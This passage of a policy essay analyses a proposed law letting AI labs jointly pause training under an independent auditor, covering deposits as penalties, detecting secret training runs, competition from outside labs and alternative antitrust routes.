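2. A pause begins when an auditor finds that a member's model can do something on a published list, such as design and train its own successor without human help. It lasts 90 days, and the auditor may extend it once by another 90. The labs may not pause for more than 180 days in total.
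3. A federal agency with no role in promoting AI appoints the auditor and pays it from a levy on the labs. Its staff have the same access as employees and may not join a lab for two years after they leave.
4. The labs may remove trade secrets from the auditor's public reports, but not from the copies sent to the agency and to Congress.
5. Any developer may join on the same terms. An official attends every meeting and publishes minutes within 30 days.
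6. Each member deposits a fifth of its annual revenue. A lab that trains a banned model during a pause loses the deposit, and its antitrust protection ends on the day it resumed training.
7. The law blocks federal, state and private antitrust suits over the pause. It does not limit claims for harm caused by AI systems, and it expires after twelve months unless Congress passes a new one.

The government could bring itself to take a lab's deposit as a penalty, because doing so would not close the lab or cut off the army's software. A lab with $25 billion of revenue would deposit a fifth of it, or $5 billion. If the lab could gain $3 billion by training in secret, and the auditor had a 50 percent chance of catching it, the expected loss would be $2.5 billion and cheating would be profitable. The chance of detection would have to exceed 60 percent to make cheating unprofitable. Congress could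 raise the deposit, but a start-up would find it hard to spare even a fifth of its revenue, and the leading labs might welcome that.

Unreported training runs would be hard to detect during a pause. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds late may be busy with an unreported training run. The method protects trade secrets because it reveals only whether a chip is in use. But the labs would still be serving customers during the pause, so most of their chips would be busy for legitimate reasons. The auditor would need people inside the companies who could see what each job was for. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such embedded evaluators, but it did so voluntarily and could presumably stop.

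The labs and the auditor might also disagree about whether a pause should begin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two careful organisations could argue about such a question for weeks while training continued. The draft therefore lets the auditor decide alone, so it matters who appoints the auditor.

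Labs outside the agreement would keep working during a pause. Goldstein and Salib estimate that the best freely available models are about six months behind the leaders, so a 90-day pause would use up half of that lead and the maximum of 180 days all of it. By the end of a 180-day pause, the followers, some of them Chinese, would be reaching the abilities that had led to it. Members would have gained six months to study the danger, which could be very valuable if they used the time well. They could not expect a second pause to achieve as much unless the followers had joined.

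Companies could spend a pause designing larger models and buying chips, then start training the day after the law expired. Congress could prevent that early start by letting any pause already under way run to its end, but it cannot stop companies from preparing.

Even a careful draft might not become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026), but President Trump could veto the bill, and his administration has already dismissed the labs' request for an exemption. One expert polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred agency guidance to any statute, because technology could make the rules obsolete and guidance is easier to withdraw. Limiting the statute to one year would avoid much of that problem, and guidance could not protect the labs from private suits.

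There are other ways to protect AI labs from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government can authorise coordination on safety without waiting for the federal government. Under the Supreme Court's rules, the state would have to actively supervise the companies, so it would need its own experts. If Congress later overrode state AI laws, the labs might lose this protection in the middle of a pause in AI development.

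The labs might also decline to use the permission. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some training, which suggests that a lab can manage a short delay without an exemption. A lab well ahead of its rivals would have little reason to let an auditor halt its work for 180 days. If the labs declined, Congress would have to order the pause itself, and labs obeying an order would not need permission to agree to one.
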